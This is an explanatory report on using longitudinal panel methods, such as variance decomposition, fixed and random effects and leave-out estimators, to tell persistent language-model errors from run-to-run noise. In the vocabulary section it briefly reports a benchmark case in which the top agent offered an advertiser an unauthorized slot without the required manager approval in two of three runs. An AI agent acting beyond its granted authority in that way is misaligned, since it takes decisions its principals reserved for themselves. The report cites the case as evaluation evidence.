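# Separating stable dispositions from noise in model errors with longitudinal panel methods

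## What it means for an error to be persistent, and how a panel shows it

Panel methods are statistical techniques for analyzing repeated records of the same units, such as the same households every year or the same firms every quarter. Economists developed them in the middle of the twentieth century to separate the lasting characteristics of a household or firm from the effects of a single year's events. The same idea applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs normally choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong minutes later. It makes some mistakes every time it is asked the question and others only some of the time. An accuracy score of 80% doesn't show how many of the mistakes are of each kind.

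AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The distinction matters because users can learn which tasks to keep away from the predictable agent, while asking several times and taking the majority answer helps only with the random one.

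### The vocabulary

A *question* is one test item, such as a programming problem, a survey item or a scenario for an agent. An *error* is an answer that the scoring rule counts as wrong, and such answers are usually, but not always, actually wrong. A *run* is one sampled answer from one model to one question under one prompt (the text the model receives).

An agent's results can differ a good deal between runs of the same task. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through a simulated working day in an organization. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director who must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager approves it. The best agent in the study, Astra 6.2, passed this task in one of three runs and made the unauthorized offer in the other two.

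A *prompt variant* is one of several wordings or formats of a question that all have the same meaning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. This report uses the wider definition because the answer format may be what makes an error recur. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training, and a *release* is a version that a company makes available to users.

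A *disposition* is a model's tendency to respond in a certain way under stated conditions. A model can have a disposition without showing it in every run, just as a fragile glass doesn't break every time someone puts it down. *Noise* is variation in results that does not recur when someone repeats the evaluation under the same conditions.

A *panel* is a dataset in which the same units appear repeatedly. Dupont-Kieffer and Pirotte (2011), in *The Early Years of Panel Data Econometrics*, contrast it with a cross-section, which observes many units at one moment, and a time series, which follows one aggregate figure over time. A benchmark that replaces its questions every month produces a series of cross-sections, not a panel, because it never observes the same question twice. The smallest useful panel for a language model is a table with a row for each question and a column for each run. Repeated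 runs under one prompt have no meaningful order in time, so such a table can show whether an error recurs but not whether the model's errors change over time. Detecting change requires runs from different checkpoints or releases.

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relation. It is 1 when their values, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they fall exactly on a descending straight line.

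### Two models that fail equally often

Suppose two models each answer the same ten questions ten times, and each gets 20 of its 100 answers wrong. Model A fails the same two questions in every run, while Model B fails each question in two of its ten runs.

If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, both models average 0.2. For each model, the 20 errors lie 0.8 above that average and the 80 correct answers lie 0.2 below it. The squared distances are 0.64 and 0.04, and their average over all 100 answers, the variance, is 0.16. Neither the average nor the variance distinguishes the two models.

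Sorting the answers by question shows how the two models differ. Model A gets two questions wrong every time and the other eight right every time, so its results never vary within a question, and the variance of its ten error rates is 0.16. Model B has an error rate of 0.2 on every question, so its variance between questions is zero. Each row of its table holds the results for one question, two 1s and eight 0s, which have a variance of 0.16.

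| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Variance between questions | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between runs of the same question | 0 | 0.16 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 |

The two parts always add up to the total. This is the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within questions

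If Y is the result and Q is the question, then Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Q]) + E[Var(Y | Q)], where E[Y | Q] is the average result on a given question. For pass-or-fail results, the variance within a question that has error rate p is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model always or never fails and largest when it fails half the time.

The *intraclass correlation* is the first part divided by the total, which gives the share of variance in single results that comes from lasting differences between units, here questions. It is called a correlation because it is also the correlation between two runs of the same question. If A fails a question once, it fails that question in every other run, so its intraclass correlation is 1. For B, a failure in one run doesn't help predict the result of the next, so the value is 0. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) therefore treats the intraclass correlation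 as the reliability of a single run.

Taking the majority answer from three runs of each question leaves A's error rate at 20% but lowers B's to 10.4%, provided B's failures are independent from run to run.

Model B's failures are spread more evenly across questions than any real model's would be. A model with an independent 20% chance of failing each time would probably, by luck, get one of the ten questions right every time and fail another at least four times. The questions would then appear to differ when they don't, so estimates have to correct for luck.

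### Where real models fall

Real models lie between A and B. In the tests by Barres and colleagues, the best agent passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If it had been like A, it would have passed the same 68.2% in all three runs. If it had been like B, with an equal and independent chance on every task, it would have passed about 97% of tasks at least once in three runs and 32% every time. It actually passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The three runs therefore had mixed results on 34% of tasks, which implies an intraclass correlation of a little under 0.5.

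Errors on programming problems can look much more like Model A's. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode coding problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Qwen-Turbo, which had the highest value, solved only about a third of the problems, but nearly always the same ones.

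The method works with numerical scores as well as pass-or-fail results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines language models that score other models' answers. Over 50 repeated trials on 29 questions, 55.3% of the variance in scores was between questions and 44.7% was within them. Here the variance between questions reflects real differences in the quality of the graded answers, so variance that persists across trials is not necessarily error.

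Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy, arguing that accuracy from a single run cannot distinguish a real improvement from a lucky sample. That seems right, but the correlation is a ratio that depends on which questions are in the test. Mixing very easy questions with impossible ones raises the variance between questions, and with it the correlation, even though the model has not changed.

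The intraclass correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of error. Model B's is zero, but if its 20% failure rate holds up week after week, that rate is itself a disposition, and only *which* runs fail is noise. Seeing whether the rate is particular to B requires comparing it with other models in the table. Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, which compares each task's success rate with a coin flip by squaring 2p − 1, where p is now the success rate, and averaging over tasks. Model A scores 1 on it and Model B scores 0.36, because B succeeds more often than not.

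### Farmers and their constants

In the best-known early panel study, Yair Mundlak, an Israeli agricultural economist, wanted to know how much labour, land, feed and other inputs each contributed to farm output. Good managers get more out of the same inputs and also tend to use more of them, so in a plain comparison across farms, some of the manager's contribution is wrongly attributed to the inputs. Nobody had a measure of management skill. In his 1961 article, Mundlak assumed that skill stays about the same over a few years and gave each farm its own constant to absorb it, as Dupont-Kieffer and Pirotte recount. His data covered 66 farms from 1954 to 1958.

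Such a constant is called a *fixed effect* when it is estimated separately for each unit, with no assumption about how the constants are distributed. Fixed-effects models predate Mundlak. Dupont-Kieffer and Pirotte trace them to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1925, and Fisher also used the term "intraclass correlation". Bellemare concludes in *Yair Mundlak and the Fixed Effects Estimator* that Mundlak found the right application for them.

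Economists usually want to remove whatever is constant about each unit in a panel. The textbook chapter *Causal Panel Designs* describes the standard method, which is to subtract each unit's average from its observations. This removes anything constant about the unit, whether or not it was measured. The remaining variation can help show, for example, whether marriage raises a person's wages, without the person's fixed traits distorting the comparison. Someone studying a model's persistent errors wants to keep the constants instead.

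Mundlak (1964) set a precedent for that in *An Economic Analysis of Established Family Farms in Israel*, where he returned to the constants in the farm data and studied them directly. From the same inputs, the most efficient farm produced 130% of average output and the least efficient 82%. Management accounted for 47% of the variance in output at given inputs, and random disturbances accounted for the rest. That 47% is in effect an intraclass correlation, with farms in place of questions and years in place of runs.

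The farms were unusually well suited to this analysis because they belonged to cooperative villages that had originally given every member the same resources. In *Plowing Through the Data*, Mundlak likens their later history to a controlled experiment with equal starting conditions, though the farms still diverged. Even so, "management" was a name for whatever stayed constant about a farm after accounting for the measured inputs, and Mundlak allowed that some of it might be a feature of the farm rather than the farmer.

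### Four reasons an error might come back

The same ambiguity hangs over Model A. Its two failed questions recur perfectly, and at least four different things could produce that pattern.

An error can recur because the model has a disposition to make it, such as a mistaken belief about a drug dose that shows up wherever the dose is relevant. It can also recur because the question is ambiguous, has a wrong answer key, or is so hard that every model fails it. The answer format may be responsible too, as when a model leans towards option A whatever the options say and the right answer is C. Finally, an earlier error in the same context (the text the model has in front of it) can cause later ones, as when an agent miscopies a figure early in a task and then builds on it. Economists call this effect of one outcome on the next *state dependence*.

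Running the same table more times cannot distinguish these explanations. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task in one class right on all three attempts, and the best agent got only 11% of them right on all three. The difficulty clearly persists, but a failure that nearly every agent shares could be a weakness common to current models or a property of the tasks, and a fourth attempt would not settle which. More informative comparisons use new questions on the same subject to test for a disposition, a different answer format to test for a habit of answering, and a fresh context to remove the earlier mistake.

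### Persistent compared with what?

Each of those comparisons changes something that the original table held fixed. An error is persistent only relative to what the researcher varied. If A fails a question in ten runs out of ten, chance is very unlikely to be the cause, but the wording, the format, the checkpoint and the surrounding software were the same all ten times, and any of them may be necessary for the failure. If rewording the question makes the error disappear, A still has a disposition to fail the question *as first worded*, but that disposition is narrower than one would infer from the ten failures.

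Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Zhou and colleagues note that the variance between runs approaches zero as the temperature does. At a temperature of zero, almost every model looks like Model A, and a perfect record of recurrence mostly shows that the randomness was turned off. Their figures come from a temperature of 0.3 and would probably be lower at a higher one.

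Economists face a similar problem with panels that cover long periods. Mundlak assumed only that management "does not change considerably over time", and only over a few years. Millimet and Bellemare (2023), in *Fixed Effects and Causal Inference*, complain that later researchers forgot the limit of a few years. A longer panel gives more data, but its constant terms capture less because fewer attributes stay fixed throughout. A worker's motivation may hold for five years but not for ten, and a country followed over a long period may have few fixed attributes.

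For language models, the trade-off applies across wordings, checkpoints and releases as well as time. It is easy to establish that an error recurs over a hundred runs of one prompt, but the result may mean little outside that prompt. An error that persists through rewording, further training and a new release would be much stronger evidence about the model, though far fewer errors will pass that test. No published study appears to have followed the same questions across runs, prompt variants and checkpoints in a single fixed-effects analysis. Existing work varies one or two of these at a time.

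## Splitting a table of errors into model, question and leftover parts

A table of one model's runs shows which questions that model keeps failing, but not whether other models fail them too. With several models in the table, an analyst can split each result into five parts:

result = overall mean + model effect + question effect + model-by-question interaction + run noise

Let y be 1 if model m makes an error on question q in run r, and 0 if it answers correctly. Then y = μ + α_m + β_q + γ_mq + ε_mqr.

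The overall mean, μ, is the error rate across the whole table. The model effect, α, is how far one model's error rate lies above or below that mean. The question effect, β, is how far the error rate on one question, averaged over models, lies above or below the mean. It measures the question's difficulty. The interaction, γ, is how far a model's long-run error rate on a question departs from the sum of those three terms. Run noise, ε, is the difference between a single result and that long-run rate.

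Zhou and colleagues used a simpler version of this method on one coding model at a time. They trace the method to generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that deals with how far a test score carries over to other questions, graders or occasions.

### Equal averages, different failures

Take two new models, again called A and B, and four questions. The entries in the first two rows are long-run error rates.

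| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of both | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Question effect | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| A's interaction | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's interaction | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models average 0.4, so both model effects are zero. Question 1 has an average error rate of 0.7, so the first three terms predict 0.7 for each model. A's actual rate is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, which gives interactions of +0.2 and −0.2. On question 2 the signs are reversed, and on questions 3 and 4 the models have equal error rates, so A and B differ only in which questions they fail more often.

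Estimating these effects requires a constraint. Adding 0.1 to both model effects and subtracting 0.1 from the overall mean would leave every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish the two versions. The usual constraint is that the model effects and the question effects each sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero along every row and column. Every effect is therefore relative to the other models in the table. If a copy of A replaced B, all of A's interactions would become zero, although A would not have changed.

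The variance splits into the same parts. The squared question effects average 0.05, the squared interactions average 0.02, and the model effects contribute nothing. Run noise, which is p(1 − p) in each cell, averages 0.17. The total is 0.24, which equals the variance of pass-or-fail results with 40% errors (0.4 × 0.6).

### Why one run per question is not enough

With the constraints in place, the table has one overall mean, one free model effect, three free question effects and three free interactions, or eight numbers for eight cells. If each cell held a single run, those eight numbers would fit any values in the table exactly, leaving nothing to estimate the noise from.

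Adding more models and questions doesn't separate the model-question interaction from noise. In a large table with the variances above and one run per cell, the leftover variance would be 0.19, but we couldn't tell from the data that 0.02 of it was persistent and 0.17 was noise. Models that gave the same answer every time could produce exactly the same table. Repeated runs make the separation possible, because two runs of one model on one question under the same conditions can differ only through noise. Any leftover variance beyond what the noise explains is due to the interaction.

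*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which concerns benchmarks that language models grade, uses three runs because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, splits scores into scenario, model, interaction and trial-to-trial noise, and reports more variance between trials than between scenarios on all nine of its metrics. By contrast, on the coding problems that Zhou and colleagues used, most of the variance was between questions.

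Even with repeated runs, the estimate of noise depends on how the analyst defines it. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models, and 10 strategies for prompting one model to reason, 30 times each on six sets of tasks. "Repeat effects" explained only 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies, and they conclude that rerun noise does not drive the variance. But a repeat effect in their analysis raises or lowers the results of a whole run. If one answer changes while the rest stay the same, the change goes into the unexplained remainder, which was 26.7% for models and 24.8% for strategies. Their analysis accounted for the systems, the questions and the interactions between them, so most of that remainder is probably run noise in the sense used here.

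Real benchmarks contain many pairs like A and B. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. A version of Phi-3-mini got 3,253 right and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239, a difference of 14. Yet on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. Had their successes been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 2,830, so shared difficulty accounts for only a modest part of the pattern. (Some of the disagreement reflects response bias, since the models differ in how well they do when a particular option is correct.)

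The data include only one result for each model on each question, so they can't show how many of the 2,158 disagreements would recur. Luo and colleagues partly get around this by assuming that the interaction has a simple shape. They place every model and every question on a two-dimensional map, where a greater distance between a model and a question means a lower chance of a correct answer. The map needs two coordinates for each model and each question, instead of a separate interaction for each of 7.8 million pairs. Noise would follow such a pattern only by accident. To check for this, they took 100 of the models, hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials.

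So one run of each model per question can reveal part of the interaction between model and question, as long as that part follows a pattern across many questions. A failure specific to one model on one question forms no such pattern, so finding it still takes more runs.

### Adding prompts and checkpoints

Each new factor adds its own average effect and an interaction with every effect already in the equation. Models, questions and prompt variants together give seven effects plus noise, and adding checkpoints raises the number of effects to fifteen.

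Only a few of these terms matter for persistence. The model-by-question interaction now covers failures that persist on average across the study's wordings and checkpoints. The model-by-question-by-prompt interaction covers failures that depend on the wording, and the corresponding term for checkpoints covers failures that appear or disappear during training. A study with one prompt and one checkpoint combines all three in a single interaction.

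The equation also has to match how the data are structured. If the same three instructions precede every question, instructions and questions are crossed, and each instruction can have an average effect. If each question has its own three paraphrases, the paraphrases are nested within questions. The second paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the second paraphrase of another, so it only makes sense to estimate a paraphrase's effect within its own question. Checkpoints are normally nested within models, unless the training schedules are similar enough to match checkpoints across models.

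*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to judge whether language learners' phrasing is appropriate, works through a simulated example with four prompts, three models and five runs. Each combination of prompt and model looks very reliable on its own, with agreement across runs between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the models differ in which responses they rate as more appropriate. This interaction between model and response is the largest source of error, at 9.5% of the variance, and rerunning one model under one prompt would not reveal it.

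Collecting more data reduces only some of the terms. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes an interaction between the system under test and the model that grades it, since a grader may be biased towards one system's answers. That bias averages out only with more graders, not with more questions. Similarly, running ten questions a hundred times will give precise estimates of a model's error rates on those ten, but it won't show whether the ten happen to suit that model.

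Constants that span many checkpoints capture less, as in long economic panels. Millimet and Bellemare add that even a trait that stays the same behaves like a changing one if its effect changes. For example, a model might keep a false belief through all of training but state it less often once later training teaches it to admit uncertainty. They suggest letting the constants hold for a stretch of periods and then shift. For a model, that would mean estimating separate interactions for early and late training, with less data for each.

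### Fixed effects, random effects and Mundlak's compromise

An analyst can treat any of these effects as fixed, as Mundlak did with the farms, or as random, with the constants drawn from a common distribution. *Fixed and random effects models* (Bell, Fairbrother and Jones, 2019) explains that with fixed effects, the results for one unit provide no information about any other, while random effects pull each estimate towards the average, most strongly when it is extreme and based on little data. If a model fails a question in all three runs, the fixed-effects estimate of its error rate on that question is 100%. The random-effects estimate is lower, because some questions with a lower true error rate will also produce three failures in a row.

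Arellano (2009), in *Static Panel Data Models*, notes that many units with few observations each give a good estimate of how much the units vary, but a poor estimate of any single unit's constant. A few units with many observations each give a good estimate of each unit's constant, but a poor estimate of how much the units vary. Language model evaluations often have both problems. With thousands of questions and five runs, we can estimate the variance between questions well, but not the difficulty of a particular question. With three models, we may know each model's average precisely but have only a very rough estimate of the variance between models. In the tutorial's simulated example, the estimated variance between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

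The choice also affects which questions the conclusions cover. In *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) cite a 1973 warning from the psychologist Herbert Clark. In Clark's example, two researchers test the same hypothesis with different samples of 20 words and get contradictory results, both statistically significant, because each treats the sample as if it were the whole language. Fixed question effects carry the same risk because they support conclusions only about the questions in the test.

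Treating units as random effects assumes that they are a sample from a larger population. That is plausible for questions drawn from a large pool and much less so for models. The leaderboard models that Luo and colleagues analyzed include several variants of the same few base models, which are hardly independent draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses random effects for questions, prompt variants and repeats, and fixed effects for the model, the temperature and the scoring method. Adding questions or repeats averages out the random parts but not the choice of temperature, so the paper recommends reporting how the results change with the settings.

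A predictor that varies from run to run, such as the length of the model's reasoning, complicates the analysis. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate on an easy question when it writes 1,000 words and 10% when it writes 2,000. On a hard question, its error rate is 70% at 4,000 words and 60% at 5,000. Within each question, the error rate falls by 10 percentage points for every extra 1,000 words. But a single line fitted to all four results rises by 14 percentage points per 1,000 words, because the model writes more on the hard question.

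Fixed question effects give the right figure, −10, because they rely only on comparisons within a question. But they absorb every difference between questions, so the analyst can't estimate whether, say, legal questions are harder than medical ones. An ordinary random-effects model can estimate that, but it assumes that the questions' constants are unrelated to answer length. Here they are clearly related, so the model's slope mixes the −10 within questions with the +17 between them. Bell and colleagues point out that such a mixture has little meaning.

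In 1978, Mundlak proposed a compromise that keeps the random effects and adds each unit's average as another predictor. In the example, the added predictor is the average length of the answers to each question. The slope for length becomes −10, as with fixed effects, and the coefficient on average length is +27, which is the gap between −10 and +17. Baltagi and Wansbeek (2025), in *The Basics of the Mundlak and Chamberlain Projections*, call the match between the two methods one of the best-known results in panel econometrics. Because the model keeps the random effects, the analyst can still estimate the effect of a question's subject. Bell and colleagues think a version of this model should be the starting point for every analysis of grouped data.

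If a wrong turn early in the reasoning makes an answer both longer and worse, the cause varies within a question and still distorts the slope under all three methods. Mundlak's device also still assumes that the constants follow a normal distribution. In simulations, Bell and colleagues found that breaking this assumption mostly did little harm, except to the estimates of the variances and of the individual constants when the outcome was not continuous. Those exceptions matter for studying persistent errors, because the outcome is pass or fail and the variances and constants are the quantities of interest.

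### When the outcome is only right or wrong

The five-part equation adds and subtracts error rates directly, so it is a *linear* model, and its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1. A *logistic* model avoids this by adding the effects as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit. The four-question table gives similar results on this scale. The model effects are still zero, and A's interactions are +1.1, −1.1, 0 and 0.

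The choice of scale matters more in other tables. Suppose model C has error rates of 10% on an easy question and 50% on a hard one, and model D has 20% and 69%. The gap between them is 10 points on the easy question and 19 on the hard one, so there is an interaction in a linear model. But D's odds of failing are about 2.25 times C's on both questions, so there is no interaction in a logistic model. Neither statistical model is wrong, so a claim that C or D has particular trouble with a question can depend on the scale.

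Both versions face the *incidental parameters problem*, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948. Each new question adds a constant to estimate, so adding questions never makes the estimates of the existing constants more precise. Errors in those estimates can distort estimates of quantities that all the questions share, no matter how many questions there are.

In a linear model, the bias is in the estimated noise variance. Suppose a model fails each question half the time, so that the true variance between runs is 0.25, and each question is run twice. The variance around the average of the two results is 0 when they agree and 0.25 when they differ, and each happens half the time. The estimate therefore averages 0.125, half the true value, and adding more questions doesn't change that. Arellano gives the general rule that the maximum-likelihood estimate tends towards (T −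 1)/T of the true variance, where T is the number of runs per question. A simple correction fixes this, but without it the noise looks too small and the model's errors look more persistent than they are.

In a logistic model, the slopes are also biased. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 questions, once in their original wording and once reworded. The model gets 700 right both times and 210 wrong both times. It gets 60 wrong only when they are reworded and 30 wrong only in their original wording. Fitting a logistic model with a constant for each question would give an estimate that rewording multiplies the odds of an error by four, when the correct figure is two.

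Chamberlain's *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (1980) proposed a remedy now known as conditional logit. The method takes the number of errors on each question as given and uses only which answers were wrong. If exactly one of a question's two answers is wrong, the odds that it is the answer to the reworded version are e^a × e^b to e^a, where a is the question's constant and b is the effect of rewording. The constant cancels, leaving e^b, which is then estimated as 60/30, or 2.

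Conditional logit drops every question that the model got wrong both times or right both times, which is 910 of the 1,000 here. Such a question has only one possible arrangement of errors, so it contains no information about b. The result would be the same if the model always failed 0 or 900 questions instead of 210. Conditional logit is a good way to measure how rewording affects the errors that can change, but it leaves out the errors that don't, which are the most persistent in the table. An ordinary logistic model with a constant for each question does no better, because the constant for a question that the model always fails goes to infinity.

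*Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (Beck, 2018) mentions that 93% of the data dropped out of one analysis of military disputes between countries. Conditional logit would also drop about 80% of the coding problems for the average model in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

A linear model with fixed effects keeps every question, but each question whose results never varied contributes a slope of zero. In the example, rewording raises the error rate by 3 percentage points over all 1,000 questions and by 33 points over the 90 whose results varied. According to Beck, researchers may report either figure as long as they understand the difference. For persistence, reporting both seems best, along with the number of questions in each group.

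Beck also argues that many researchers worry needlessly about the incidental parameters problem, which arises when the number of groups grows while each group stays small. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so adding enough runs would in principle remove the problem, but three or five runs are too few. In Beck's simulations with 50 groups, the ordinary logistic estimate had a typical error two and a half times that of conditional logit with three observations per group, and still about a fifth larger with 20.

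Random effects can also keep questions that are always answered right or always answered wrong in a logistic model, because pulling the estimates towards the average keeps them finite. But if most questions are like this, their estimates cluster at the two extremes, far from the bell curve that random effects usually assume. The plain linear split is usually the safer way to measure how much of a model's error persists.

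### Ten models and 74.9 million ratings

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) applied the linear split with random effects to word ratings from 10 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models had between 14 and 235 billion parameters. They rated 107,083 words on 14 scales that psychologists had previously used with people, including how exciting, concrete, or masculine or feminine a word is, how closely it relates to morality, and the age at which people learn it. Each model rated each word five times on each scale at a temperature of 1, which produced about 5.4 million ratings per scale and 74.9 million in all.

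Their equation is the same as the one above, with words in place of questions. They use "Trait" for the word effect, which is the consensus among the ten models, not a trait of any one of them. "Bias" is the model effect, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. "Idiosyncrasy" is the model-by-word interaction, and "Residual" is the run noise.

On average, the interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) to 34.0% for gender association. Arousal (excitement) had the second-highest share, at 22.6%. Consensus accounted for 32.1% on average, which leaves about half to the models' general leanings and run noise.

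Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether their method would find an interaction in simulated data that had none. For each scale, they simulated 100 datasets, drawing new word effects, model effects and noise with the variances they had estimated, and fitted the full equation to each. The spurious interaction was always below 0.033% of the variance, whereas the interaction in the real data was at least 4.8% on every scale. With five ratings for every model and word, chance is not a plausible explanation for the real interaction.

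The simulation can't rule out a misleading interaction caused by the form of the equation, which treats the model effect as a constant shift across all words. Suppose one model uses the full seven-point scale while the others stay between 3 and 5. Its ratings will be too high for some words and too low for others. This will appear as interaction, although it comes from how the model uses the scale in general and not from a distinctive response to any word.

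Kriegmair and Wulff's other test is more persuasive about content, because they looked for the same peculiarities in different ratings. For each model, they tried to predict its deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, using a form of regression that keeps the coefficients small. They then made the same prediction from the other models' deviations. A model's own deviations were better predictors for all ten models, explaining between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance on average. With the raw ratings, which still include the consensus and the general leanings, the ratios were only 1.16 to 1.49. So when a model's rating of a word departs from the other models' ratings on one scale, its ratings of that word tend to depart in related ways on other scales. The ratios don't measure how accurate the predictions were, so even a threefold advantage could leave most of the deviation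 unexplained.

These deviations are not necessarily errors, because there is no correct rating for how exciting a word is and each model is compared only with the average of the ten. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, between 0.48 and 0.67, so a model that departs from the consensus may sometimes be closer to human opinion. The method still applies to the study of errors, as does the finding that models can differ persistently on particular items after allowing for their overall tendencies.

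Nearly every scale also had just one prompt, so the 16.9% includes deviations that would disappear with different wording as well as those that would persist. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict a model's behavior in other tasks.

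## Removing sampling noise from the estimates and choosing how many repeats to run

A model that fails a question in three of five runs has an observed error rate of 60% on that question, but its long-run rate could easily be 40% or 80%. Chance makes some questions look harder for the model than they are and others easier, so observed error rates vary more across questions than long-run rates do.

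### Why observed error rates vary too much

If a model's true error rate on a question is p, its observed rate over R independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/R around p. Across a whole set of questions, this noise adds to the real differences:

observed variance = true variance + average p(1 − p)/R

Suppose a model answers several thousand questions five times each. Its mean error rate is 0.3, and its observed error rates on the questions have a variance of 0.062. We know neither the true variance nor the average p(1 − p), but by the law of total variance they add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If V is the true variance, then

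0.062 = V + (0.21 − V)/5

which gives V = 0.025. The average p(1 − p) is therefore 0.185, and a fifth of that, 0.037, is the noise in the observed variance. More than half of the apparent differences between questions came from chance. The intraclass correlation is 0.025/0.21, or about 0.12, whereas the uncorrected variance would have given 0.30. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls from 25 percentage points to 16.

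Adding questions doesn't remove this bias, which the previous section described as an underestimate of run noise. In *Firm Wage Effects*, a review of research on why some employers pay more than others, Kline (2024) explains that an estimate can be right on average while its square is too large on average. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average, but the squares of those errors are all positive, so they add up.

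Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much sampling noise distorts estimates on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Two models had answered each problem 1,000 times, which gave nearly exact error rates to check against. Wang then drew only five answers per problem to estimate how much the gap between the two models varied from problem to problem. Without a correction for noise, the estimate was typically off by 70% of the true value, even in simulated samples of 2,000 problems. The correction reduced the error to an acceptable level.

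### Comparing some runs with others

One way to remove the noise is to compare two runs, because the noise differs from run to run. In the example, the model fails 30% of questions in any one run. If all questions had the same true error rate, it would fail 9% of them in both runs, or 90 out of 1,000. With a true variance of 0.025, it fails about 115 out of 1,000 in both. The extra 25 per 1,000, or 0.025, is the covariance between the two runs, which measures how far their results rise and fall together. The covariance equals the true variance because the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other.

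With more than two runs, an analyst can split them into halves, average each half for every question, and take the covariance between the two sets of averages. Kline notes that several wage studies have done this with random halves of the workers. The method is simple, but the result depends partly on the random split. Averaging the covariance over every pair of runs avoids this.

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, developed a more general version. For a table of runs, the analyst sets one run aside, predicts its result from the other runs of the same question, and repeats this for every run. The covariance between the results and the predictions estimates the true variance. This estimate is right on average because no result contributes to its own prediction.

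Suppose a model failed a question in two of five runs. Squaring the observed failure rate gives 0.4² = 0.16, which on average overestimates the square of the true rate. Multiplying each run's result (1 for failure, 0 for success) by the failure rate in the other four runs removes this bias. For each failed run, one of the other four also failed, so the product is 0.25. For each successful run, the product is 0. The average over the five runs is (0.25 + 0.25)/5 = 0.10. Averaging this figure over all questions and subtracting the square of the overall error rate estimates the true variance between questions.

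When every question has the same number of runs, the leave-out method gives practically the same answer as subtracting the average noise. It becomes useful when the number of runs differs between questions. Suppose an agent fails half of its questions 5% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and often runs out of time on the harder half, so the easy questions end up with ten completed runs each and the hard ones with two. The true variance is 0.051, and noise adds 0.065 to the observed variance. An older method assumes that the noise is equally large on every question. It would estimate the noise mostly from the easy questions, because they have more runs, and would subtract only 0.020. The corrected variance would be 0.095, nearly twice the true figure. The leave-out method estimates the noise separately for each question and subtracts the right amount on average.

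The method assumes that the runs are independent. If three of an agent's five runs took place during the same website outage, their shared failure would look like a lasting property of the question. For data like this, Kline and colleagues recommend setting aside the whole group of related observations, so that the prediction for any of the three runs uses only the two runs outside the outage.

### Wages in Veneto

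Kline and colleagues designed the estimator for a harder problem than analyzing a table of runs. Economists often describe a worker's wage as the sum of a constant for the worker, a constant for the firm and noise. They can estimate the firm constants only from workers who change employers, and many firms have few such workers. The estimates are therefore very noisy, which makes firms seem to differ more in pay than they really do.

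Kline illustrates the correction with social security records from the Veneto region of Italy for 1999 and 2001. For each worker who moved, the method fits the equation without that worker and predicts that worker's wage change. Multiplying the actual change by the prediction error gives an estimate of the noise that is right on average. The method combines these estimates to measure how imprecise the firm constants are, then subtracts the resulting noise from the variance of the constants.

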